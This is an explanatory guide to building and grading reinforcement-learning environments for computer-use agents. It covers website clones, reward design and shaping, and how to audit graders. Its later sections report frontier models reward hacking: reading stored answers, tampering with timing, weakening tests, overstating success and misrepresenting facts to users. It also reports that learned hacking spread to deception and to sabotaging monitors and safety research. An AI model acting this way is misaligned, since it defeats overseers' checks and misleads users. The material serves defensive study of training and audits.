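Programming interfaces, or APIs, let the agent send commands directly to the software instead of using the screen. A single command might replace a dozen clicks. Because WebArena's sites run on the researchers' own machines, *SkillWeaver* (2025) could take their API commands from the official documentation and give them to agents. The customer-support environment in *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026), from Uber, has both API tools and web pages. An agent trained only on the API tools would get no practice with the pages, so it would fail if a customer's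 system had no API.

Epoch AI found that agents can do much of OSWorld with little or no use of the graphical interface. For example, an agent might edit a spreadsheet with a Python script and never open a menu. That's fine if the designer only cares about the finished spreadsheet, but if the goal is to teach the agent to use unfamiliar software, the designer should prevent it from running scripts or track how often it does.

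Some tasks require an agent to both use an interface and write code. In *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), from Alibaba, an agent must explore a running application, write a program that behaves the same way, and look at the result on screen. In one set of runs, the median attempt had about 280 tool calls, with about 9 switches between the interface and code editing per 100 calls.

The designer also decides whether the agent can take several actions before it gets a new screenshot. Wang and colleagues allowed this without specifically rewarding it. During training, the average number of actions per turn rose from about one to between 1.4 and 1.9, and attempts became 33% to 45% shorter. The most common combination was typing text and then pressing a key. When agents double-clicked or right-clicked, they nearly always took no other action in that turn, perhaps because the results of those clicks are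 harder to predict. Wang and colleagues think the step limit caused the change, since agents that ran out of steps got lower rewards.

### One mail application, many inboxes

Wang and colleagues use a mail clone to show how a single application can support many tasks. The clone can start with an empty inbox, a few threads about a project deadline, or a large backlog. Only the data changes between tasks, and loading the data for a task is called state injection.

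Suppose the task is to reply to Priya's latest message about the deadline and archive her older ones. An attempt would work like this:

1. The training software creates a random session ID, which goes into every request to the clone.
2. A setup script sends the clone a "set" request containing the inbox as structured text, including messages, labels and unread counts. The clone stores this as the session's initial state.
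3. The agent opens the application and works on the task. The clone records each change in the session's current state and leaves the initial state alone.
4. The grader requests both states and a list of the differences, which should contain the new reply and the archived messages. The list leaves out details such as when the agent last viewed a message, so reading an email doesn't count as a change.
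5. The session expires an hour after its last use. A "reset" request clears it sooner and brings back the clone's default data, so the software has to inject the inbox again before another attempt.

Session isolation lets several agents use the same running clone at once, because each request affects only its own session. For a group of eight attempts, the software creates eight session IDs and gives each session its own copy of the same inbox. One agent can then clear the backlog without changing what the others see. OSWorld 2.0 isolates sessions with an ID in a browser cookie.

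Without isolation, the first agent to archive Priya's messages would change the task for the other seven. Some might fail because they couldn't find the messages, and others might get credit for the first agent's work. WebArena's sites have no isolated sessions, so running eight attempts safely in parallel would require eight copies of the site.

State injection can also go wrong if a setup script uses the wrong command. The clones have a second command, "set_current", which changes the current state but not the initial one. If a script used it to load Priya's messages, the list of differences would include all of them before the agent had done anything. Wang and colleagues warn their coding agents not to confuse the two commands.

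### How clones go wrong

One copy of a website can look more faithful than another but work less well. In *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared automatically built copies of five websites with copies that people had helped to build. In a blind comparison of 14 page states, three annotators judged the automatic copies more faithful in 12 and called the other two ties. But the automatic copies passed 63% of the functional tests, compared with 77% for the copies that people had helped to build.

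The program that builds a clone is also a poor judge of it. Xie, Cai and colleagues compared 229 pairs of reports, each with one report from the builder and one from an independent verifier. The verifier found defects in 39 of the pairs. The builder's own checks had passed in 219 of the 229, so at least 29 of the defective cases must have passed them. (The two reports in a pair didn't always cover exactly the same version, so the builder may not have missed every one of these defects.)

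In training logs, a dead button typically shows up as a cluster of tasks with a pass rate of zero, in which agents click the same spot repeatedly. An intermittent bug is harder to find and can do more damage. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini, gives an example in *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*. When a clone of a sales system is busy, it returns data that is several minutes old. The agent makes sensible decisions based on the old data, gets penalized and learns to send follow-up emails instead of updating sales records. After deployment, it would still avoid updating records, even though that feature works. Likely signs in the logs are agents repeating updates they have already made and pass rates that drop when more attempts run at once.

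If a reset is incomplete, changes from one attempt carry over to the next. Attempts at the same task then start from different screens, and some get rewards for work the agent didn't do.

Data that is too clean can cause problems that don't show up in the training logs. Every message in an injected inbox might have a clear subject line and a correctly spelled name, while a real inbox has typos, missing fields and threads that changed topic months ago. The agent can have a healthy pass rate during training and struggle only when it starts work on real mail.

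A clone may also have buttons that the real product lacks. If the mail clone has a button that archives everything from one sender, attempts may suddenly get shorter once agents discover it, but after deployment they will look for a button that isn't there. Agents also never learn to use real buttons that the clone leaves out.

The clones that Wang and colleagues built leave out logins, network delays, rate limits and rare server failures, which is a known limitation. Auriel W describes a related fault, in which an environment returns a default value when a request takes too long. The agent learns that the action always works immediately and never learns to retry, so its logs would show hardly any waiting or retrying. On a slow website, the same agent might click before the page has loaded or report that it sent a message when it didn't.

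One of OSWorld's setup scripts contained a similar mistake. It pressed the down arrow eight times to reach the ninth line of a document, which worked only if the word processor had finished loading.

Uber's environment deliberately includes failures, missing data and ambiguous responses, although Arora and colleagues don't test whether this makes agents more reliable in real work. These errors are part of the task and the agent can learn to handle them, but it can't fix a crash in the training software. Wang and colleagues show the agent an error message when one of its actions fails, but if the connection to the model's server breaks, their software retries up to five times and then discards the attempt at the task.

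Even a few undetected crashes can distort training. In the earlier pivot-table example, 2 of 8 attempts succeeded and each got an advantage of +1.73. If a crash makes the grader reject one of them, its advantage becomes −0.38, and training makes its correct actions less likely. Auriel W's rule of thumb is to fix the environment before blaming the model if the environment causes more than 5% of attempts to fail. That limit is lenient, because if 5% of attempts break at random, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one broken attempt (1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 34%).

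### An acceptance checklist

A team can catch most of these faults before training starts.

1. Load the same state 20 times and compare the data and the first screenshots. Any difference needs an explanation.
2. Make changes in one session and check that a second session stays the same. Repeat this with as many sessions as training will use.
3. Have a person or program that didn't build the clone try every control, save a change and reload the page.
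4. List the actions available in the clone and in the real product, and account for every one that appears in only one of them.
5. Compare the injected data with a sample of real records, looking at typos, missing fields, duplicates and length.
6. Slow down some responses and make others fail. The agent should see a delay or an error, never a false success.
7. Run a trial batch, read some of the attempts in full and count the failures that the environment caused. Make sure the software removes those attempts before they can affect the model.

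## Specifying the reward

A clone that loads and resets correctly still needs a grader for every task. Training reinforces whatever the grader accepts, so any difference between what it checks and what the designer wanted affects what the agent learns.

### Six kinds of grader

| Grader | Cost | What it can check | Typical errors | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | Almost none | Whatever the game counts | Points that don't match the real goal | Games in which points track winning |
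| Final-state check | Code for each task, then very little per attempt | Anything the software stores | Missed side effects; unusual but correct results rejected | Office work, websites, settings |
| Unit tests | Writing the tests, then running code for each attempt | A program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Wrong programs accepted because no test covers the fault | Bug fixes, new functions |
| Answer matching | Almost none, given an answer key | Short final answers | Correct answers rejected because of their format | Mathematics, looking up facts |
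| Rubric | An expert's time to write the criteria, plus model calls | Open-ended work that splits into parts | Missing or badly chosen criteria | Reports, medical advice |
| Model as judge | One or more model calls per attempt | Anything the model can read | Plausible but wrong work accepted | Tone, free-form answers |

Answer matching depends heavily on details such as how the software handles spaces and punctuation, even though it looks like the safest option. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of grader errors. In one, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of answers that were all mathematically identical to the correct ones. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

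Unit tests more often err by being too lenient. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that the tests leave out. One researcher told Barber and Denain that unit tests also can't measure good design, since many solutions may pass the same tests while some make much better engineering decisions. However, tests that a language model writes can be too strict. In another study in the survey, 62% of model-written tests for code repairs rejected the known correct repair.

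A final-state check can test the wrong field even when it queries the right database. Auriel W describes a customer-support environment that rewards the agent when a ticket's status changes to "resolved". The agent can earn the reward fastest by clicking "resolve" without fixing the customer's problem.

Designers can combine graders to save money. One system in the survey runs a cheap answer checker first and sends only the rejected answers to a small language model. This made each training step 6% slower and raised the trained model's score by 2.6 to 2.8 points. But spending less on the grader can waste more money than it saves. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at $200 to $2,000, while the startup Mechanize estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on computing per task during training.

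### Sparse and dense rewards

A sparse reward depends only on whether the agent reaches the goal, such as 1 for a finished expense report and 0 for anything else. It's simple to define, but an agent that gets 29 of 30 steps right gets the same 0 as one that does nothing. A dense reward also scores steps along the way. This gives the agent something to learn from before its first full success, but the designer has to choose more things to reward and can get any of them wrong.

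Arora and colleagues combine a sparse reward with a continuous score in their customer-support environment. The sparse reward depends on the outcome and on whether the agent broke any rules, while the continuous score penalizes repeated tool calls, errors and unnecessary steps. If the continuous score counts for too much, the agent might skip looking up the refund policy because that takes an extra step.

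*UI-Mate* (2026), from Tencent, describes a computer-use agent whose training can use information about individual steps while leaving the final reward at 0 or 1. A teacher model compares the attempts in a group and marks the steps that made progress, caused an error or recovered from one. Training then weights the steps differently, keeping the average weight within each attempt at 1. The method needs at least one successful attempt for comparison, and the quality of the weights depends on the teacher's judgement.

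### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide an agent towards a goal, known as reward shaping, can easily change which behaviour is best. Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), a set of slides, gives the example of a bicycle on a road with four positions and a goal after the last one. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move between positions and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each trip back and forth earns 1 point. With no time limit, the bicycle earns the most by going back and forth forever instead of reaching the goal.

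In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if it has this form:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ assigns each state a number, usually a rough estimate of how promising the state is. If the bicycle's four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and there is no discounting (γ = 1), a move forward adds 3 to the reward and a move back subtracts 3. Going back and forth once now gives a total bonus of zero, and the agent still loses 2 points.

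The same cancellation happens on any route. The bonus on a later step counts for less because of discounting, so the total over three steps is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero, every policy that starts in s₀ gets the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀), so the bonus can't change which policy is best.

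The proof needs some conditions, which Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, and Klassen set out:

- The potential depends only on the state, not on the action the agent took to get there.
- In a task that never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, so γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero.
- In a task that ends, the potential is zero in every final state. Otherwise an agent could gain by stopping in a state with a high potential.
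- If γ is 1, every policy must eventually reach an end.

The potential can change during training, as long as each bonus uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus based on transitions may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Because the potential must be zero at the end of an attempt, potential-based shaping gives no lasting credit for unfinished work. In an office task, for example, the potential might be the share of an expense form that the agent has filled in. An agent that fills in 90% and gives up earns 0.9 in bonuses, then loses 0.9 when the attempt ends. Potential-based shaping also has no effect on the basic form of GRPO, which gives each attempt one total reward. All the attempts in a group start in the same state, so without discounting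 they get the same total bonus, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Shaping can help only if the training method uses the rewards of individual steps.

Even then, the theorem covers only which policy is best, not how quickly the agent finds it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, because it can steer the agent away from useful states. An ideal potential would equal the total reward the agent could still earn from each state, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, potential-based shaping trained a humanoid robot barely faster than ordinary shaping did, though its bonuses were easier to tune.

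### The boat that didn't finish the race

In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats, but they score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on that score. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it circled, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept crashing, catching fire and going the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than human players'.

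DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that is not potential-based. A bonus based on a potential, such as the distance covered along the course, would have given no net reward for circling, because the boat would lose on one half of the circle what it gained on the other. But adding this bonus to the game's score would not have fixed the problem. By the theorem, potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the original reward, and if that reward is the score, the best policy is still to circle. The designer first needs a reward for finishing the race, and can then add shaping to it.

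### A grader for an expense report

The designer of an office task has to write the whole definition of success. Suppose an agent in a clone of an expense application receives this instruction: "File a report for my Lisbon trip and submit it to my manager. Leave out personal spending, and claim no more than €50 for dinner." The account holds an unfinished report from another trip and five receipts: a hotel for €320, a train for €45, a second copy of the train receipt, a dinner for €62 and a museum ticket for €18. The correct claim is 320 + 45 + 50 = €415.

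The grader could work like this:

1. Compare the final state with the starting state. If the agent changed another report, deleted a receipt, edited the bank details or messaged anyone except the manager, return 0.
2. Find the new report. If there is none, or more than one, return 0.
3. For the hotel, the train and the dinner, add up the money claimed against each receipt. An expense is correct if its total is exactly right.
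4. Count the invalid claims: the museum ticket, the duplicate and anything without a receipt.
5. If all three expenses are correct, there are no invalid claims and the agent has submitted the report to the manager, return 1.
6. Otherwise, return 0.5 × (correct expenses − invalid claims) / 3, or 0 if that is negative.

The first step deals with forbidden side effects. Arora and colleagues compare the number of records at the start and end, which catches agents that create extra ones. But an agent that deleted the old report and created two new ones would raise the count by one, just as a correct attempt does, so the grader should compare the records themselves. It should also ignore harmless changes, as the mail clone's list of differences does.

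The third step adds up the claimable amount for each receipt, so it accepts different correct solutions. One agent might enter the hotel as a single line, and another as two nights at €160. One might claim €50 for dinner, and another might enter the full €62 and mark €12 as personal. Comparing the report line by line with a reference solution would not treat these as equal.

The last step gives partial credit. A report with the hotel and train right but the dinner at €62 gets 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.33. If it also claims the museum ticket, it gets 0.17. Partial credit lets GRPO learn from a group in which no attempt fully succeeds. But unlike potential-based shaping, it can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent can either stop with 0.33 or continue and risk getting 0. It should continue only if its chance of full success is above 33%. If the multiplier were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the threshold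 would be 60%, and the agent would have more reason to hand in incomplete reports.

The grader should withhold the reward if the agent causes side effects, but it should not give points for avoiding them. If it gave points for leaving the old report alone, an agent could earn them by doing nothing.

A check of the database also can't detect a false statement to the user. The agent might file everything correctly and then wrongly tell the user that it claimed the full €62 for dinner. Arora and colleagues found that when they rewarded only outcomes, agents misrepresented constraints in about 40% of the attempts that earned a reward, and invented facts in about 4%. For this task, the designer could check the amounts in the agent's final message with code and use a model to judge the rest.

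### Testing the grader

As a minimum test, *UI-Mate* requires every grader to give a reward of 0 for the starting state and 1 for a reference solution, which is a finished version of the task. Wang and colleagues run the same test. It catches tasks that are already complete at the start and graders that crash or read the wrong file.

A bad grader can still pass this check. Suppose the grader for the Lisbon trip returns 1 if the agent has submitted a new report totaling €415, and 0 otherwise. The starting state has no such report and the reference solution has one, so the grader passes. The table compares this grader with the full one on some other final states.

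| Final state | Correct reward | Total-only grader | Full grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One line for "travel, €415" with no receipts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct report, but the agent deleted the old one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hotel entered as two nights at €160 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dinner entered as €62, with €12 marked as personal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

(The total-only grader fails the last case because it adds up the full amounts, which come to €427.)

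*UI-Mate* treats the minimum test as a check of internal consistency only, because the reference solution and the grader can share a misunderstanding of the task. This is also a reason to have separate agents write them. *UI-Mate* adds two more kinds of test. In one, the grader should reject a successful state that has been changed into a plausible but wrong one. In the other, it should accept a different correct solution. The grader also reports each requirement separately, so that a rejection comes with a reason. If a repair fixes one problem but makes the grader fail an earlier test, the repair is undone.

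### When the grader accepts failures

When an agent rarely succeeds at a task, a grader that accepts only a small share of failures can still reward more failures than successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and the grader accepts every success but also 3% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the grader accepts all 20 successes and about 29 of the 980 failures. About 60% of the rewarded attempts are therefore failures, and the measured pass rate is 4.9%, more than twice the real one.

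In general, if p is the true success rate, a is the share of failures the grader accepts and b is the share of successes it rejects, then:

share of rewarded attempts that are failures = a(1 − p) / [a(1 − p) + (1 − b)p]

With the same grader and a true success rate of 50%, only 3% of rewarded attempts are failures. To keep that share below 10% when the success rate is 2%, the grader can accept no more than about 1 in every 440 failed attempts. A grader that is good enough late in training can therefore be inadequate at the beginning, when successes are rare.

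This doesn't necessarily mean the agent will learn to fail. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model a grader that makes random errors. The average reward is a for a failure and 1 − b for a success, so the difference between them is:

J = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.03 and b = 0, J is 0.97. A success is still over 30 times as likely to be rewarded as a failure. The rewarded failures also have little in common, so over many attempts training favours the actions that lead to success. If J is zero, the rewards give no information about whether an attempt succeeded, and if J is negative, training favours failure.

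Some experiments fit this model. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But a Llama model's performance collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30%, which J alone wouldn't predict. Wrong acceptances also seem to do more harm than wrong rejections. In a study of code generation with J fixed at 0.3, models scored 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 with no errors.

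The main danger is errors that follow a pattern. If the 29 accepted failures in the example all contain a single line for €415, the agent can repeat that pattern, and training makes it more common. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether errors follow a pattern matters more than the error rate. Language models find such patterns easily, so designers need separate defences against them.

### When the grader rejects correct work

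Answer matching often rejects correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct. Gupta and Joshi report that such checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science, where there are more ways to phrase an answer.

Rejecting a correct attempt does the most harm when successes are rare. If one of eight attempts succeeds and the grader rejects it, all eight rewards are zero and GRPO learns nothing from the group. If four succeed and the grader rejects one, three are still rewarded and GRPO can learn from the group. In one comparison, a model trained with a rule-based checker averaged 51.8, and correcting the wrong rejections raised this to 54.5. Agents can also learn habits that avoid rejection. One model started answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

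Cai and colleagues estimate the rate of wrong rejections by rechecking a random sample of rejected attempts. Suppose a grader accepts 100 attempts and rejects 900. A more careful grader rechecks 90 of the rejected attempts and finds that 5 were correct, which suggests that about 50 of the 900 were wrongly rejected. If all 100 accepted attempts are correct, the original grader is rejecting about 50 of 150 correct attempts, or a third.

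Designers can use the estimate to correct training, but rescaling the rewards doesn't work with GRPO. For a grader with a = 0.03 and b = 0.10, Cai and colleagues' formula changes a reward of 1 to (1 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 1.11 and a reward of 0 to −0.03. GRPO compares rewards within the group, which cancels this change and leaves the advantages exactly as they were, so the correction has to come after that step. With real graders, such corrections have added 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward, so fixing the grader may be a better use of time.

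### How noisy model judges are

A model judge can grade work that code can't, but it often makes more mistakes. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, according to Gupta and Joshi. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. If the language model had the same error rates on a task where 2% of attempts succeed, about 95% of the attempts it rewarded would be failures. Another model was stricter, accepting 2% of wrong answers but rejecting 39% of correct ones.

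Small differences in a judge's scores can also have large effects. If a judge gives seven attempts 0.70 and the eighth 0.71, GRPO divides each score's difference from the mean by a tiny standard deviation. The eighth attempt then gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single success among seven failures would get, even though the 0.01 difference may be noise. *UI-Mate* avoids this by dropping the division, as Dr. GRPO does.

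Arora and colleagues use several judges together to reduce the variation. This works less well if the judges make the same mistakes. In one study, the combined verdicts of nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent verdicts. A judge below some minimum accuracy may also do more harm than good. In another study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

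Rubrics break the judge's task into specific questions. For a medical answer, the designer can ask whether it recommends emergency care, names the right dose and mentions a dangerous interaction. But the judge can still be wrong about each item. When checked against a panel of leading models, a weak judge wrongly credited 10% of items in medical rubrics and 20% in science rubrics. The rubric may also omit something, which a better judge can't fix. In one experiment, a model trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, compared with 35.9 when the rubrics were written with one.

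These numbers may not apply to office work. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that measured how grader errors affect the training of agents on long tasks.

It still makes sense to run the code checks first and use the judge only on attempts that pass them. Suppose 100 expense reports pass the code checks, and 40 come with a misleading message to the user, as in Arora and colleagues' environment. A judge with the MATH-500 error rates would accept about 13 of those 40 and 50 of the other 60. It would reduce the share of rewarded reports with misleading messages from 40% to about 21%, but it would also reject 10 good reports.

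## Finding and closing ways to cheat the grader

The grader for the Lisbon trip, which checks only the total, has a flaw that an agent could find once and exploit in every later attempt. That would be reward hacking. Such flaws can be in the grader's code, the files around it, the simulated world or the judgement of whoever scores the result.

### Four parts that can fail

The success criterion may be incomplete. The CoastRunners boat exploited a score that left out finishing the race, and coding agents exploit tests in a similar way. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi on training its MiMo language models, describes how agents under pressure to pass more tests increasingly wrote code that suppressed errors, loosened checks on inputs or changed settings just for the evaluation. Such code is more likely to pass the tests but harder to maintain, so the grader also needs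 to score what the tests leave out.

The agent may be able to reach the grader or the answer. METR, an independent evaluator, asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast version of a program. The scoring software had already computed the correct result for comparison. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 found that result and submitted it, and also interfered with the timing. A stricter test of correctness wouldn't catch this, because the submitted answer is correct. The designer has to move the stored result somewhere the agent can't access.

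The simulator may have a bug. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the research institute MIRI, mentions a simulated body that was supposed to learn to walk but instead exploited a bug to slide horizontally. The body did move in the simulated world, so the designer needs to fix the physics as well as the reward.

The judge may be easy to sway. In another of Rogero's examples, a robot claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover in front of it instead, which fooled the human observer into thinking it had succeeded. Models that act as judges have their own weaknesses. OpenAI built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, but it also happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT then started mentioning them.

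Some cases are hard to classify even after reading the whole attempt. In one programming task, METR's agents often assumed the answers were stored nearby and wrote code to read them, but no answers were there. METR counted this as reward hacking because the models may have learned to do this in training. A stricter definition would have given a lower rate of reward hacking.

### How often frontier models cheat

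METR tested an early version of o3 on two sets of programming and AI research tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench. It detected reward hacking in 0.7% of HCAST runs and roughly 30% of RE-Bench runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. One possible reason for the higher rate is that the agent could read the entire scoring function in RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the harness was different.

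Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR gave it one RE-Bench task 20 times with each of several instructions and counted how often its first response included a plan to hack. With the original instruction, 16 of the 20 responses did. Adding "Please do not cheat" also gave 16, and asking for methods the task's designer likely intended gave 19. Telling o3 that the work would help Alzheimer's researchers gave 14. Differences of two or three runs in 20 could easily be chance. o3 also seemed to know that hacking was not what the user wanted. When METR asked it 10 times whether one such plan followed the user's intention, it said no every time.

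Measurements from 2026 cover more models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating by agents in its cybersecurity tests, which require them to find a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the language model misses some cases. The Decoder lists the rates for each model.

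Rogero collects several other results. In one, Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had a model audit 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's hack rates on coding problems with no legitimate solution. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article, reports a figure from METR for its hardest tasks. A June progress report from METR (2026) describes that figure as a minimum.

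| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | AISI's cybersecurity tasks | Runs with attempted cheating | 14.1% (67 of 475) | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5 | Same | Same | 11.4% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | Same | 12.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Same | Same | 9.1% | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Same | Same | 7.8% | The Decoder |
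| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of METR's MirrorCode | Attempts that tried to hack | About 80% | Rogero |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro | Successes that retrieved a known solution | 63% | Rogero |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Impossible coding problems | Hack rate in two conditions | 37.5% and 20.0% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Several models | METR's hardest tasks | Successful runs with cheating | At least 16% | *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* |

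The rates vary so much partly because they measure different things. AISI counts attempts to cheat, including failed ones, while Cursor's figure is a share of successes. The rates also depend on the task. Mythos Preview has the lowest rate in AISI's tests, but on the impossible problems it cheated at least 20% of the time, even though that was the lowest rate of the models compared.

It is unclear whether cheating has become rarer. Barber and Denain write that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the past year, although their interviewees still ranked it as a top concern. But METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and Rogero cites studies with conflicting results. Cursor found that more capable models generally hack more, except for GPT models.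 The same was true on the ImpossibleBench benchmark, except for Claude models, while on the SpecBench benchmark more capable models hacked less. These studies used different tasks and detectors, so they can't establish a general decline.

Frequent cheating can also make a capability score almost meaningless. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those runs and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. (OpenAI had to approve the post that reported this, although METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

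Ordinary users also encounter some of this behaviour. According to Rogero, the research group Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions and found that agents overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work at high rates. Nearly 2% of the sessions had a severe case.

### What else a model learns from cheating

A model that learns to cheat its grader may also start to misbehave in ways that nobody rewarded. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025. According to Rogero's summary, Anthropic found that learning to reward hack made models deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research far more often.

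Anthropic then tried to remove this behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The behaviour disappeared from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only the chats might have concluded that the problem was solved.

A method called inoculation prompting worked better. During training, the developer tells the model that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that exploits a grader is then following its instructions, so training doesn't reward it for disobeying them. The model still exploits graders, which at least shows the developer where they are weak.

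Researchers don't understand well why this works, and later work has found gaps in it. Anthropic recommends it as one defence among several. The study also covers what happens after a model has learned to hack, so it doesn't show how many commercial models have reached that point or how much hacking it takes.

### How to audit an environment

The audit should begin before training, while a flaw can still be repaired without having affected the model.

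The highest-scoring attempts are a good place to start looking for cheating. METR did this on RE-Bench, where impossibly good scores stand out, and found reward hacking in three groups of tasks. It then read every run on those tasks and found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't scored high.

Checking unusually high scores doesn't work for a pass-or-fail grader, which gives a successful cheat the same 1 as honest work. On HCAST, where many tasks are graded this way, METR had a language model flag suspicious runs and then checked them by hand. It also compared this method with checking high scores on a set of RE-Bench runs. The model found four cases of cheating and high scores revealed three, with two cases in common. If the methods miss cases independently, a standard estimate of the total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, so high scores alone would miss about half and the model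 about a third. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason to use both methods.

Xiaomi's audit also looks for correct work that the grader rejects. A coding agent attempts each task four times. An auditing agent then receives all four attempts with their full logs, the instruction, the tests and a reference solution. It writes down what a correct solution requires, then judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the reward. If an attempt passed but the auditor thinks it's wrong, the tests may be missing something. If an attempt failed but looks right, the tests may be too strict, or something may have crashed.

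The next step is to run an agent that tries to cheat. Xiaomi's "hack agent" checks whether cheating methods from early experiments still work, then looks for new ones. It found many that had never come up in training and that the existing clean-up had missed.

The next step is to compare the rewards with the results of checks that the agent can't see, such as hidden tests. An agent that writes the expected outputs of the visible tests into its program will probably fail on new inputs. Hidden tests won't catch an agent that copies a published fix, because the fix is correct. They may also add little if the audit already uses a good judge. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, compared hidden tests with a model judge and with a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only minimally.

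The fourth step is to hide the answers from the agent. In Xiaomi's software-repair tasks, agents often looked up the official fix for a bug instead of working it out. Xiaomi now deletes leftover patches, build logs, grader outputs and compiled files that might reveal the solution. It keeps the project's history only up to the version the agent has to repair, and it blocks network access to later versions. It leaves the libraries the project needs in place so the agent can rebuild the program offline.

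The last step is to repair the flaws and run the audit again. Xiaomi's repairs repeatedly left weaknesses that the hack agent found in the next round, so Xiaomi kept repairing and auditing until the agent could no longer cheat successfully in any environment. A repair can also break a working grader, so for tasks with a reference solution, Xiaomi checks that the relevant tests fail without that solution and pass with it, with the same results in eight reruns.

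The audit has to continue during training, because the agent changes and may find a way to cheat that the hack agent missed. Xiaomi regularly reviews attempts for this reason. In its coding tasks, a grading model also checks for attempts that relied on a leaked or outside answer, and confirmed cases get a reward of 0. In the final training runs, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts.

That rate is low, but Xiaomi measured it with its own tools, which can count only the cheating they detect. Each training step used about 25,000 attempts (1,568 tasks with 16 attempts each), so a rate just under 2% could still mean hundreds of hacks per step.

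### Should training penalize cheating?

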